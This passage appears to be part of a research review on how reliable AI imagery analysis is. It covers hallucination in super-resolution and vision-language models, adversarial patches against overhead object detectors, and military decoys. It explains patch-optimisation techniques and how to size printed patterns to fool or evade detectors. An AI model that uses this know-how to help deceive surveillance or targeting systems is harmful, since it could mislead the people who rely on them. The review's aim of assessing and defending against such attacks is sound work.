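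The results depend heavily on the model. On aerial images from the United States, an early version of *opensr-test* classified 87 percent of the output of one model, SR4RS, as hallucination and 5 percent as improvement. It classified 12 percent of the output of another, SuperImage, as hallucination and 78 percent as omission. ESAOpenSR has since updated the test images and the ways of measuring distance. The first three columns of figures below compare 16 × 16 pixel patches by content, using a version of CLIP trained on overhead images. The last column compares single pixels by brightness.

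| Model | Hallucination | Omission | Improvement | Hallucination, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperImage | 6% | 85% | 9% | 20% |
| opensr-model | 11% | 69% | 20% | 34% |
| SR4RS | 31% | 35% | 34% | 73% |
| LDM baseline | 60% | 23% | 17% | 61% |
| Satlas | 70% | 9% | 21% | 80% |

The two models with the least hallucination also leave out the most detail. SuperImage is reliable mainly because it changes the image so little. SR4RS adds the most real detail when the software compares patches, but it adds nearly as much false detail. Its hallucination rate is 31 percent by one measure and 73 percent by the other, so a single rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

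The reference images can also be at fault. Aybar and colleagues found more hallucination in every model when they used VENµS satellite images as the reference, and these turned out to be blurrier than their stated 5-metre resolution. Some of the detail counted as false may therefore have been real. The current test sets contain only 178 images in total, mostly from the United States and Spain.

A hallucinated patch may also contain no false building, only the wrong texture in a field, which a building detector would ignore. *Beyond Pretty Pictures* (Retnanto et al., 2025) compared super-resolved Sentinel-2 images with much sharper Pléiades Neo images and tested how well they worked for segmentation. The hallucination score was a particularly poor guide to usefulness. Plain enlargement got the best hallucination score because it adds no fine detail.

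Among the models Retnanto et al. tested, the one with the most hallucination used a single image, and the one with the least combined several images of the same place. This is expected mathematically, because images from different passes are slightly offset, so each adds new equations for the same unknowns, as long as nothing on the ground has changed.

Donike and colleagues, whose model appears in the table as opensr-model, offer a partial remedy. Their model starts from random noise, so they can run it several times on the same image and map how much each pixel varies. If the model draws a roof in a different place each time, the high variation marks the roof as unreliable. But if it draws the same false roof every time, the variation is low and the roof looks reliable.

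Such a shared mistake is plausible in unfamiliar places. Donike and colleagues trained their model on everyday photographs, then on Sentinel-2 images from around the world, and finally on more than 300,000 pairs made from US aerial images. The worldwide images had 10-metre pixels at best, so nearly everything the model learned about real landscapes at 2.5 metres came from the United States. It could consistently add American-looking detail to a village in Niger.

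In *DiffFuSR*, Sarmad, Kampffmeyer and Salberg (2025) sharpen 12 Sentinel-2 bands to 2.5 metres and report less hallucination than earlier models on the same benchmark. They sharpen the visible bands first, then use the result to guide the others. This keeps the bands consistent, but a false edge in the sharpened visible image could carry over into the infrared. An analyst comparing the two might then mistake the infrared edge for independent evidence that the visible one is real.

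### Objects in a written answer

Vision-language models can invent objects in their answers. An answer such as "two ships are moored at the pier" may not show where the supposed ships are.

The simplest test asks whether an object is present. *RePOPE* (2025) describes the standard version, POPE, which uses 500 everyday photographs and asks six questions about each: "Is there a dog in the image?", for example. Three of the objects are present and three absent. There are three ways to choose the absent ones:

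- at random
- from the objects that are most common in the whole collection
- from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture.

The last is meant to be the hardest. With overhead images, an example might be a question about ships in a harbour that has none. *DDFAV* (2024) adapts the test to overhead images under the name RSPOPE.

Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50 percent. Accuracy alone can hide a tendency to report absent objects. For example, a model that confirms 95 percent of the objects that are present but also 30 percent of those that are absent has an accuracy of 82.5 percent, which sounds reasonable. The test also counts every unlabeled object as absent. People who label overhead images sometimes miss small objects, and the test then marks a correct "yes" as wrong.

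*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader test, with 2,023 questions about overhead images. Experts added questions whose correct answer is "no" and questions that assume something false, such as asking where the ship is when there isn't one. A user new to satellite images could easily ask the second kind by mistake. The team argues that models lean towards "yes" because their training has too few examples where the right response is to say no or correct the question.

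They traced this in one model by reading its most probable answer at each layer. "No", the correct answer, had a high probability at several of the middle and later layers, but "yes" overtook it at the last layer. This suggests that the model had some of the right information but lost it before answering, although a single example can't show how often that happens. The team's remedies include correcting the final scores with those of earlier layers, warning the model that a question may contain a false assumption, and training it on 30,000 questions, half of them misleading. The best remedy raised the share of answers without hallucinations by 21.6 percentage points.

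A model that misreads the type of image can also report objects that are not there. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model wrongly described a greyscale satellite image as a colour one. When they asked what was in the lower right corner, it reported ten buildings, but there was only farmland. A standard object test might miss the cause of this error, because the model's first mistake was about the sensor.

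In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination in longer answers. Their benchmark, RSHBench, has 371 image-question pairs covering counting, location, colour and other details. Each model had to explain its reasoning before answering. Three AI judges then checked each response for statements that the image did not support and decided by majority whether it contained a hallucination.

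| Model | Responses with any hallucination | Responses with an unsupported claim about an object or its class |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 33% |
| GLM-4.6V | 50% | 35% |
| GeoZero (overhead images) | 50% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 52% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61% | 44% |

These high rates don't mean that the models invented an object in a third of their responses, because the last column also includes real objects with the wrong class and some false claims that an object was absent. That column is less strict than the first, since it counts a claim if any judge who found a hallucination tagged the claim as an object error. The judges were also imperfect. When two agreed, the third gave the same verdict 79 to 93 percent of the time.

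Longer responses are also more likely to contain an error. A response that makes eight separate claims, each with an 8 percent chance of being wrong, has a 49 percent chance of containing at least one error. The models could therefore get most individual details right and still produce these figures. They are also older than today's best models, which may do better.

According to Liu and colleagues, the errors occur mainly because the model either fails to find the right part of a large image or finds it but picks up too little detail. They tested a method that uses the model's own internal attention to zoom in on the relevant area, first roughly and then closely. With it, GeoZero's hallucination rate fell from 50 to 39 percent, and its rate of unsupported object claims fell from 33 to 28 percent. This suggests that the two problems explain some of the hallucinations, but probably not all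 of them.

A model can give a correct final answer and still describe an object that isn't in the image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, in which a model describes a swing-like structure with a triangular roof and a hanging seat where the image shows no such thing. They point out that training usually rewards only the final answer, so a model can succeed with false reasoning. They instead give 40 percent of the reward for the answer and another 40 percent for supported reasoning and for removing unsupported claims. This raised average accuracy on four tests by up to 11.6 points, but accuracy doesn't measure how many false objects remained.

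### What an attacker adds

People who worry about attacks can accept all of this and still object that frequency is the wrong measure. An attacker can cause a false detection where it will do the most harm, just before someone makes a decision, whereas the place and time of ordinary errors depend on the terrain, the weather or the model.

The vision-language models that Fu and colleagues tested surely made ordinary mistakes too, but they described the attacker's chosen false scene only when they were attacked. A model can be wrong often and still almost never make the specific error that would help a deceiver.

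Ordinary errors are also easier to estimate. If a random sample of 1,000 building outlines contains 10 false ones, the error rate is about 1 percent, with a margin of roughly 0.6 percentage points. The user can allow for that when estimating the number of buildings in a country. Suppose someone adds 20 false aircraft at one airfield to a worldwide list of a million. A random sample of 1,000 has only a 2 percent chance of including any of them. The estimated precision would stay the same, but the list for that airfield would be badly wrong.

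Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors of Gilmer and colleagues, makes a similar point in a dissent within the paper. He argues that for security, the number of possible errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. He also thinks it is unrealistic to plan as if attackers were never present, or as if they were always present. If p is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, a model's expected accuracy is

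(1 − p) × ordinary accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

A defence is worthwhile if attacks are frequent enough for the gain under attack to outweigh the loss in ordinary use. In one comparison in the paper, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Its gain under attack was therefore about 13 times its ordinary loss. An attacker is very unlikely to have tampered with 7 percent of a global archive, but might have tampered with more than 7 percent of the images of a contested airfield during a war.

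Ordinary errors are less scattered than the contrast with chosen errors suggests. They cluster, because a detector can misidentify the same kind of rock or shed again and again. A dataset with a 1 percent error rate overall could have a 20 percent rate in one desert district, and a worldwide sample would hardly show it. Users who care about a particular district need a sample from that district. Ordinary errors can also persist, since a detector that mistakes a rock for a ship on one pass may well do so on every later pass.

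An attacker could exploit the errors that a detector makes reliably by copying them, without computing an adversarial pattern. With an open-source model such as Skylight's, anyone can run public images through the software and note which harmless objects it reports as ships. Finding errors by trial may not take long. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across handwritten digits and showed them to a model hardened against small perturbations. Half the time, they needed no more than six tries to make it misread a digit. Making a detector report a chosen object would be harder, because satellite images are much more complex than digits and the digit test counted any wrong answer.

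## Whether a pattern on the ground still works when seen from above

An attacker who copies a rock that a detector already mistakes for a ship doesn't need much precision, but a computed pattern is easier to disrupt. The attacker chooses exact pixel values on a screen, and ink, sunlight, air and the optics of a distant camera alter them before they reach the model. People who consider engineered patterns a serious threat expect enough of the pattern to survive, while people who worry more about forgery or ordinary error doubt it. So far, researchers have had some success at hiding real cars from detectors in images taken at low altitude. The one full-size outdoor test described here that also looked for false objects found none on its printed patterns.

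### From the printer to the pixel

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scan with the colours they had requested. The printed colours were on average 46 percent less saturated. Half differed from the requested colour by more than 14 units on a standard scale of colour difference, where people can just notice a difference of about 1.

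Light and air then change the colours again. In a simple model, the sensor records

signal = haze + light × transmission × reflectance

where transmission is the share of the light that gets through the air. Suppose a pattern has dark squares that reflect 10 percent of the light and bright ones that reflect 70 percent. If the air lets through 80 percent and adds haze worth 5 percent, the sensor records 13 and 61 percent in full sunlight, so the contrast falls from 60 points to 48. Shade reduces it further. Software that corrects for the atmosphere can restore part of the loss. A drone 100 metres up looks through very little air, while a satellite looks through the whole atmosphere.

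A flat square on the ground also looks shorter in one direction when the camera is tilted. Its apparent length is its real length times the cosine of the camera's angle from the vertical, which is 89 percent of the real length at 27 degrees and half at 60 degrees.

Fine detail suffers most, because each pixel records roughly the average of everything it covers. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera count how many cells of the pattern fall across one image pixel:

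ρ = R × g / s

Here R is the number of cells across the pattern, s is its width in metres and g is the ground sample distance. Their pattern has 256 cells across 2 metres. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, ρ is about 7, meaning that each pixel is about 7 cells wide and averages about 51 cells. If neighbouring cells have unrelated colours, averaging n of them divides the typical contrast by √n, which is about 7 here. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the resolution of the sharpest commercial satellites, averaging would divide the contrast by about 38, and the whole pattern would be less than 7 pixels wide. A pattern with larger cells keeps more contrast but gives the attacker fewer cells to colour.

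The number of pixels a pattern covers limits its effect on a detector. In the toy detector described earlier, a patch moves the logit by about 0.025 for each pixel value it covers. Raising the score of empty tarmac from 0.02 to a threshold of 0.4 means raising the logit by 3.5, which takes about 140 values. At three colour values per pixel, that is a square of 7 × 7 pixels, or 2.1 metres wide at 30 centimetres per pixel. If printing and haze halve the contrast, the attacker needs 10 × 10 pixels, or 3 metres. With Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels, the same squares would be 70 and 100 metres wide. Real detectors will differ, but a pattern always has to cover enough pixels, so its size on the ground must grow with the ground sample distance.

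### Optimising for conditions nobody controls

Attackers usually prepare for all this with optimisation over random transformations, also called expectation over transformation. In each round, the software picks an image x and a random transformation T, such as a rotation, a change of size or dimmer light. It applies T to the pattern P, pastes the result into the image and measures the loss. The attacker looks for the pattern that minimises

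average over x and T of L(x with T(P) pasted in)

A pattern that works at only one size or angle does badly on average, so the optimisation favours patterns that work across the whole range, though their effect in any single image is weaker. Shrestha and colleagues measured this weakening for a hiding attack in simulated aerial images. When they fitted a separate printable pattern to each of 24 images, with no random transformations, a segmentation model missed the vehicle every time. A single pattern optimised for all the vehicles and viewpoints hid only 42 percent of the same vehicles. Success on one image is therefore weak evidence that a single printed pattern will work outdoors.

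To keep the colours realistic, attackers add a non-printability score to the loss:

NPS(P) = sum over the pattern's pixels p of the distance from p to the nearest printable colour

For example, colours can be written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. If the nearest printable colour to pure green (0, 1, 0) is (0.1, 0.65, 0.3), a pure green pixel adds √(0.1² + 0.35² + 0.3²), or 0.47, to the penalty. A pixel in a printable colour adds nothing. The painted cloud pattern was designed with a similar penalty, based on paints instead of inks. Attackers often also add a smoothness term called total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels.

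The score only discourages unprintable colours, and researchers usually compute it from a generic list of inks. Shrestha and colleagues instead allowed only colours measured from their own printer's output. They expected this to weaken the attack, but compared with a generic set of colours, the measured ones clearly did better against three of six ordinary segmentation models and worse against two of four detectors. Neither the number of colours nor their saturation explained the difference, and the team leaves the cause open. Palettes that matched the measured one in number of colours, lightness and saturation but had different hues hid between 3.5 and 13.6 percent of vehicles from one model.

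Other practical limits weakened the attack far more. The same model missed 4.2 percent of the vehicles when the pattern was 1.2 metres and the team could choose every pixel freely. When the team also removed fine detail, restricted the colours and made the pattern resemble an ordinary cargo marking, the model missed 0.1 percent.

### Cars that score lower

The best outdoor result is for an attack that hides real objects. Andrew Du, who also led the painted cloud pattern study with a different team, tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector to which his group had white-box access. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), they filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They either laid a 1.19 × 0.84 metre printed sheet on a car's roof or placed three strips on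 the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide.

Their loss combined the highest objectness score in the image with small amounts of the non-printability score and the smoothness term. During optimisation, they scaled the pattern to roughly its real size in the scene and varied its rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. The table shows how far the cars' objectness scores fell, with ranges covering different cars, lighting and motion.

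| Place and pattern | Optimised, pasted into images | Random, pasted into images | Optimised, printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, sheet on roof | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Side street, strips around car | 81% | 22% | 25–57% |
| Car park, sheet on roof | 88% | 51% | 25–79% |

On the side street, the roof sheets worked about as well in print as in the image files. The car park results are much less convincing. The scores of two of the three cars there fell by 25 and 49 percent, but random patterns pasted into car park images lowered scores by 51 percent. Covering the roof could therefore explain the whole effect on those two cars. Du and colleagues did not film a printed random sheet, which would have shown whether the adversarial pattern itself made a difference.

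Software can still report a car after its score drops. If a car starts at 0.9 and loses a quarter of its score, it still has about 0.67, and most operators' software would report it. In the team's example images, one car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288, and two others fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. Software with a threshold of 0.4 would miss all three cars, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 would let it report two of them.

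Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of this work and added a layout with strips on only two sides of the car. Strips on three sides worked best in the image files, lowering objectness by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for the roof sheet, but the roof sheet worked better outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on the road surface and exact placement, whereas the roof sheet moves with the car.

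However, Woo and Lee credit the outdoor results in this comparison to Du and colleagues, and the scores and numbers of frames are the same in both papers. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical results, but those outdoor measurements are the same ones that Du and colleagues interpreted as evidence of a realistic threat.

Woo and Lee's new digital results cast doubt on both teams' conclusion that adding simulated rain, snow and fog during optimisation makes a pattern weaker. The teams based that conclusion on objectness, which fell less when weather was added, but mAP fell more. The detector's mAP was 56.2 without a pattern, 6.0 with the roof pattern optimised without weather, and 4.1 with the one optimised with weather. The patterns optimised with weather also lowered mAP more in the other two layouts, whether or not the test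 images contained weather. An attacker who wants the detector to miss cars would care more about mAP than about the average fall in objectness score.

### Twenty-two videos in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested whether patches could both create false detections and hide real objects. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, they attacked four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One had learned only from everyday photographs. The team had trained the other three further, one each on images from satellites, aircraft and a low-flying drone. They used Lee and Kolter's patch method, which pushes the detector's output away from what it reports on the clean image.

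In image files, the patches caused many false detections and sometimes hid real objects nearby. An adversarial patch of 160 × 160 pixels cut the drone-trained detector's mAP from 71 to 14, while a random patch of the same size left it at 71. The adversarial patch reduced average recall only from 77 to 74. The detector therefore still found nearly as many vehicles as before, so most of the drop in mAP must have come from false boxes that outranked the real ones.

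The team then printed patches on fabric and several kinds of paper. The main ones were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. The team fixed patches to the roof of a Jeep and laid others along its route through a property in the Californian desert, while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet (122 metres). They ran all four detectors on the footage, so the test included white-box attacks and transfer between models.

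No printed patch worked in any frame of 22 videos. The detector drew no false boxes on the patches, and the patches did not hide the Jeep. This is an especially poor result for creating false detections, because one false box in one frame would have counted as a success. The detector did report objects elsewhere in the desert that weren't there, but those were ordinary errors.

Hartnett and colleagues checked for a simple mistake. The detector reported many objects when they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, and none in a photograph of a white wall. A patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked. Printing alone therefore didn't destroy the pattern, and the pattern could work in desert scenes. But the detector reported no false objects in a phone photograph of the whole Jeep with patches attached, where each patch appeared smaller.

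They suspect the size of the patches, and the numbers support them. The satellite images they used have pixels 0.3 metres wide, so a patch of 160 pixels represents a square of

160 × 0.3 = 48 metres

on the ground. The printed sheet was 1.2 metres wide, 40 times narrower, and had about 1,600 times less area. A satellite with 0.3-metre pixels would record it as a square of 4 × 4 pixels.

The drone was much closer, but the pattern probably still appeared too small in the image to work. If the camera had an 80-degree field of view, which is typical of small drones, a frame 1,920 pixels wide would cover about 205 metres from the drone's full height of 122 metres. The sheet would be about 11 pixels across, or 7 percent of the intended 160. In the team's digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5 percent removed the effect completely, as did resizing the image behind it. To span 160 pixels from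 122 metres, the sheet would have to be about 17 metres wide.

For one patch, the team varied the size at random from half to double during optimisation and saw no improvement outdoors. This was a weak test of the remedy, since 7 percent is far outside that range. Size may not be the only problem, because a printed patch with 320 × 320 pixels in one close-range frame still produced no false boxes.

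The attack was also poorly prepared in other ways. Its optimisation included no random transformations, apart from the changes of size for that one patch, and no penalty for unprintable colours. The satellite-trained detector was weak, with a mAP of 5 on its own test images, compared with about 22 for the baseline model from the dataset's publishers. Hartnett and colleagues judged the video results by looking at frames, without calculating a rate. They acknowledge most of these limits and still conclude that such patches are not a serious threat to overhead detection for now. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a patch designed at the wrong scale fails.

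### Tests with scale models

Because full-size tests need vehicles, drones and permission to fly, several teams have used models instead. All three of the studies below concern hiding.

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, compared patches for hiding aircraft from ten detectors. They scaled each patch in proportion to the aircraft, which avoids the mismatch in the desert test as long as the attacker prints a suitable size for each aircraft. The table gives the average precision with a patch on each aircraft, with the result on clean images set to 100. The first column of figures shows results for patches computed on the same detector that they were used to attack.

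| Detector | Optimised patch | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 6 | 94 |
| SSD | 25 | 76 |
| Faster R-CNN | 33 | 81 |
| YOLOv3 | 59 | 95 |
| YOLOv5x | 74 | 97 |
| Swin Transformer | 74 | 89 |

The older detectors lost most of their performance, while the last two kept about three quarters of theirs even against a white-box attack applied to image files. Patches with 50 × 50 cells usually worked about as well as patches with 150 × 150. This helps an attacker, because a distant camera would blur out much of the finer pattern.

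Lian and colleagues ran two physical tests. In the first, they photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs into images from a public dataset. In the second, they filmed model aircraft from different angles and distances. The first test accounts for the effects of printing and photographing a patch, but not for the effects of viewing it from far above. The team reports successful examples from both tests but no overall success rate.

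In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) put four plain coloured squares on each aircraft instead of a fine pattern, and used only the detector's outputs to choose the colours and positions. In image files, this hid 80 percent of the aircraft from a version of YOLOv5, compared with 3 percent for random noise. They then put coloured paper squares on four metal model aircraft and photographed them with a fixed camera. The detector missed all four, although the colours and positions had shifted slightly. Plain squares may suit distant cameras better because they have no fine detail to lose. But the test covered only four models from one viewpoint, so it can't show whether the squares would work from another height or angle. The team also did not repeat it with randomly chosen paper squares.

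Shrestha and colleagues reported that their pattern failed when they printed it and stuck it on two die-cast vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without the pattern, at distances chosen to imitate a full-size vehicle seen from a drone. In 21 of the 24 pairs of photographs, the equivalent drone height was within the range they had simulated. The detector found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

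Zero successes in n attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which gives 13.3 percent for 21 attempts. The team compares this with a simulated rate of 12.1 percent, which the test can't rule out. If the true rate were 12.1 percent, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7 percent of the time. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to seven attempts, for which the limit is 35 percent.

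The pattern also had little effect in the simulation, where the detector used for the photographs missed 5.1 percent of the vehicles with the optimised pattern and 3.4 percent of those with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. The lack of an effect on the models is therefore weak evidence that printing ruins a pattern that works well in image files. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the 13.3 percent limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

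### Why the results differ

| Study | Goal | What the team filmed or photographed | Result with printed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Hiding | Full-size cars from 40 and 60 m | Objectness fell by 25–80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Creation and hiding | A full-size Jeep, mostly from 122 m | No effect in 22 videos |
| Lian and colleagues | Hiding | Model aircraft and close-up patches | Successful examples, no rate |
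| Guo and colleagues | Hiding | Four model aircraft, fixed camera | Detector missed all four |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Hiding | Two model vehicles, equivalent to 21–49 m | No successes in 21 pairs |

The attackers in the two full-size tests prepared very differently, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Du and colleagues optimised their patterns on 780 images of the side street and 500 of the car park, taken from the same heights as the later videos. They also matched each pattern's digital size to its printed size. Hartnett and colleagues optimised theirs on existing images of other places and then printed them at a fraction of the intended size. A determined attacker would prepare more like Du's team. Someone planning to deceive a satellite could buy earlier images of the site but would still have to guess which model the target uses.

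Height probably matters too. In a simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, a 2-metre pattern seen from almost directly above hid 69 percent of vehicles from one segmentation model at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it hid 29 percent when the camera was within 10 degrees of the vertical and none beyond 60 degrees. The rate varied much less with daylight, from 11 to 17 percent. The simulation used only three vehicles, so the exact rates are uncertain.

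A long lens can make up for height, so ground sample distance, the width of ground each pixel covers, is a better guide than altitude to whether a pattern will still work. The coarsest images in that simulation had pixels covering about 25 centimetres, which is still finer than the sharpest commercial satellite images.

The choice of detector is a less likely explanation. Hartnett and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, while Du and colleagues attacked YOLOv3. When Lian and colleagues compared the two detectors, Faster R-CNN was more vulnerable, although their patches were meant to hide aircraft.

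The teams disagree partly because they count success differently. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, detectors missed 3 to 7 percent of vehicles with an optimised pattern and 1 to 5 percent of vehicles with an ordinary marking of the same size. Depending on the detector and the pattern, about a third to nine tenths of the apparent success came from putting any marking on the vehicle. In a hiding test without such a control, almost any large sheet can look like an effective attack.

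### How little evidence there is on creation

Success at hiding cars is only partial evidence that printed patterns could make a detector report cars that aren't there. It shows that printed colours can affect a detector from 60 metres away, but a sheet on a car also covers part of the car. Shrestha and colleagues found that, of all the vehicle pixels, one model lost 11 percent that were under the pattern and only 2 percent that were elsewhere. A pattern that works mainly by removing evidence of a vehicle can't make a detector report one on bare ground, where the pattern has to supply the evidence.

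The failed desert test is almost the only outdoor evidence on whether a pattern can create false detections from above. Tang and colleagues tested aerial patches at reduced scale, and the painted cloud pattern exists only in image files. The most encouraging result for an attacker comes from Hartnett and colleagues, whose printed patches caused false detections in phone photographs taken close up. This suggests that a much larger print might work from above.

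Creating a false detection would be easier in some ways than hiding a real object, because the pattern doesn't have to fit on a car roof. The attacker could use a field or a large flat roof and make the pattern's cells big enough for the sensor to record. But covering a 48-metre square would take about 1,600 sheets of the size used in the desert, and any analyst who opened the image would see the pattern.

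A better test would place an optimised pattern, matched to the sensor's pixels, beside a random pattern of the same size and count the false boxes on each. If the optimised pattern produced no false boxes in 100 independent images, its true success rate would probably be below 3 percent. None of the teams described here has photographed a printed pattern from a satellite.

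## Whether a plain decoy does the same job

Satellites have photographed aircraft painted on the tarmac of Russian air bases, decoys that could be designed without access to a detection model's parameters. Finabel (2025), a body for cooperation between European armies, quotes US military doctrine, which defines a decoy as "an imitation in any sense of a person, object, or phenomenon" meant to deceive an enemy. A decoy that makes a detector report an aircraft is a creation attack, just like an adversarial patch with the same effect.

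If real attackers prefer the easiest method, as Gilmer and colleagues argue, they have little reason to compute a pattern when a painted decoy would work. A decoy is probably better for creating a believable object at a chosen place. But nobody seems to have published a test of both on the same detector for overhead images, and computed patterns may have uses that decoys lack.

### Why a detector reports a decoy

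A detector learns in training to tell aircraft from their surroundings by features such as the outline of the wings, a shadow, a typical range of lengths and a position on an apron. A decoy has many of these features. Its maker only has to know what the real aircraft looks like, and the same decoy should work on many detectors because they all learned from real aircraft.

The copy doesn't have to be perfect. In the toy detector described earlier, empty tarmac has a logit of −3.9, an aircraft that scores 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, and the reporting threshold, a score of 0.4, has a logit of −0.4. A silhouette therefore has to raise the logit by only 3.5 to be reported, which is 57 percent of the 6.1-point gap between empty tarmac and the real aircraft.

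A plain decoy is harder to tell from a real aircraft in coarse images. A Tu-95 bomber is about 46 metres long, or roughly 150 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel, which is enough to show that a painted one is flat. At 3 metres per pixel it is about 15 pixels long, and little more than the outline remains. A computed pattern with fine detail, however, works worse in coarse images.

Flat paint also casts no shadow. An object of height h casts one of length

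h / tan(e)

where e is the sun's angle above the horizon. The Tu-95's tail fin is about 12 metres high. At the latitude of Engels-2, a Russian bomber base, its noon shadow ranges from about 6 metres in June to 45 metres in December. Someone could paint a shadow too, but it would be the right length for only part of the year.

A computed pattern depends much more on the model than a plain decoy does. Lian and colleagues computed a patch on YOLOv2 to hide aircraft, and it nearly defeated that detector. Swin Transformer, however, kept 86 percent of its average precision with the same patch and 89 percent with random noise, so the computation added almost nothing against that model. Other patches transferred well, and one computed on Swin Transformer cut Faster R-CNN to 30 percent, slightly lower than a patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself. An attacker who doesn't know the target model can't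 tell how well a patch will transfer.

Computed patterns can also end up resembling decoys. *Phantom Sponges* (2022) describes patterns that fill images, though not overhead ones, with false detections. The patterns computed to produce detections of cars or people seemed to consist of thousands of tiny cars or people. For some detectors, drawing an object may be the most efficient way to raise the score for its class.

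Flat pictures have caused false detections at street level. *Ghost Attack* (2026) summarises work by Nassi and colleagues, in which driver-assistance systems mistook projected pictures of pedestrians and road signs for real ones. The distorted road art in *PHANTOM* succeeded every time in simulated sunny and cloudy weather once the car was within 7 to 8 metres. The paper argues that such pictures cope better with changes in light and weather than computed textures do. A flat picture should fool a camera directly overhead even more easily, because a silhouette and a real aircraft have the same outline from above.

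### Painted bombers and inflatable launchers

A satellite image of Engels-2 from 29 September 2023 shows a finished painted silhouette of a Tu-95 and a second in progress, according to The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron*. The finished one has a black cockpit and tyres across its middle, like the real bomber beside it. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) lists painted aircraft at four more bases: Mozdok, Belbek, Gvardeyskoye and Krymsk.

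On 2 April 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published an image of a Su-30 fighter painted on the ground at Kirovskoe, in occupied Crimea. According to The Defense Post, the ministry reported that at least 12 other bases had similar paintings and judged that Russia wanted to confuse Ukrainian targeting. The image also shows a real helicopter parked on the painting. The ministry said helicopters regularly landed on the silhouettes, which ruined the deception. Another ministry image, in Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs*, shows a painted submarine beside a real one.

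These images are good evidence that the decoys exist, but they don't show whether any software reported a painted aircraft as a real one. The War Zone says the Engels silhouettes might work against low-resolution satellites but not against sharp images or radar. It also suggests that Russia may want to confuse missiles that compare their infrared camera images with stored pictures, but says the effect on those missiles is unclear. The Aviationist says the paintings have probably prevented some attacks, but gives no example.

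The closest official statement about software concerns hiding aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. In The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, the reporter connects this with the silhouettes, but Moore does not. She gave no test results, but if she is right, ordinary tyres can hide an aircraft from these models without anyone computing a pattern.

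Both sides also use three-dimensional decoys. Sandboxx's *Inflatable tanks and artillery* describes a Russian regiment's inflatable tanks, fighter aircraft and air-defence launchers, some with heat packs to deceive infrared cameras. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* reports that one manufacturer's inflatables cost up to $100,000 each and that four soldiers can set one up in ten minutes. It adds that drone operators can tell a fake tank from a real one fairly easily. Even so, an operator who suspects a decoy may hesitate, which UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* counts as a benefit.

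The best evidence that decoys work is about fooling people rather than software. In the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, two US Army officers describe Ukrainian copies of Patriot air-defence equipment, made of painted wood, metal and broken parts. Russian drones often send back low-resolution video, so the copies don't need much detail. Soldiers stay nearby and move the copies around to make them look used. By May 2025 Russian officials had claimed at least five destroyed Patriot systems, and later that year they claimed up to five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still operating Patriots, which the officers take as a sign that the decoys worked. The comparison is loose because a battery has several parts that Russia might count separately, and officials may exaggerate.

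Software that analyses one image at a time could be easier to deceive than these drone crews, because it can't detect that an aircraft never moves. However, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that advanced algorithms would quickly reject a plain inflatable F-35, so a decoy must also imitate the activity and signals of a real one. He was giving an opinion about future opponents and didn't cite a test.

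### The painted aircraft that nobody bombed

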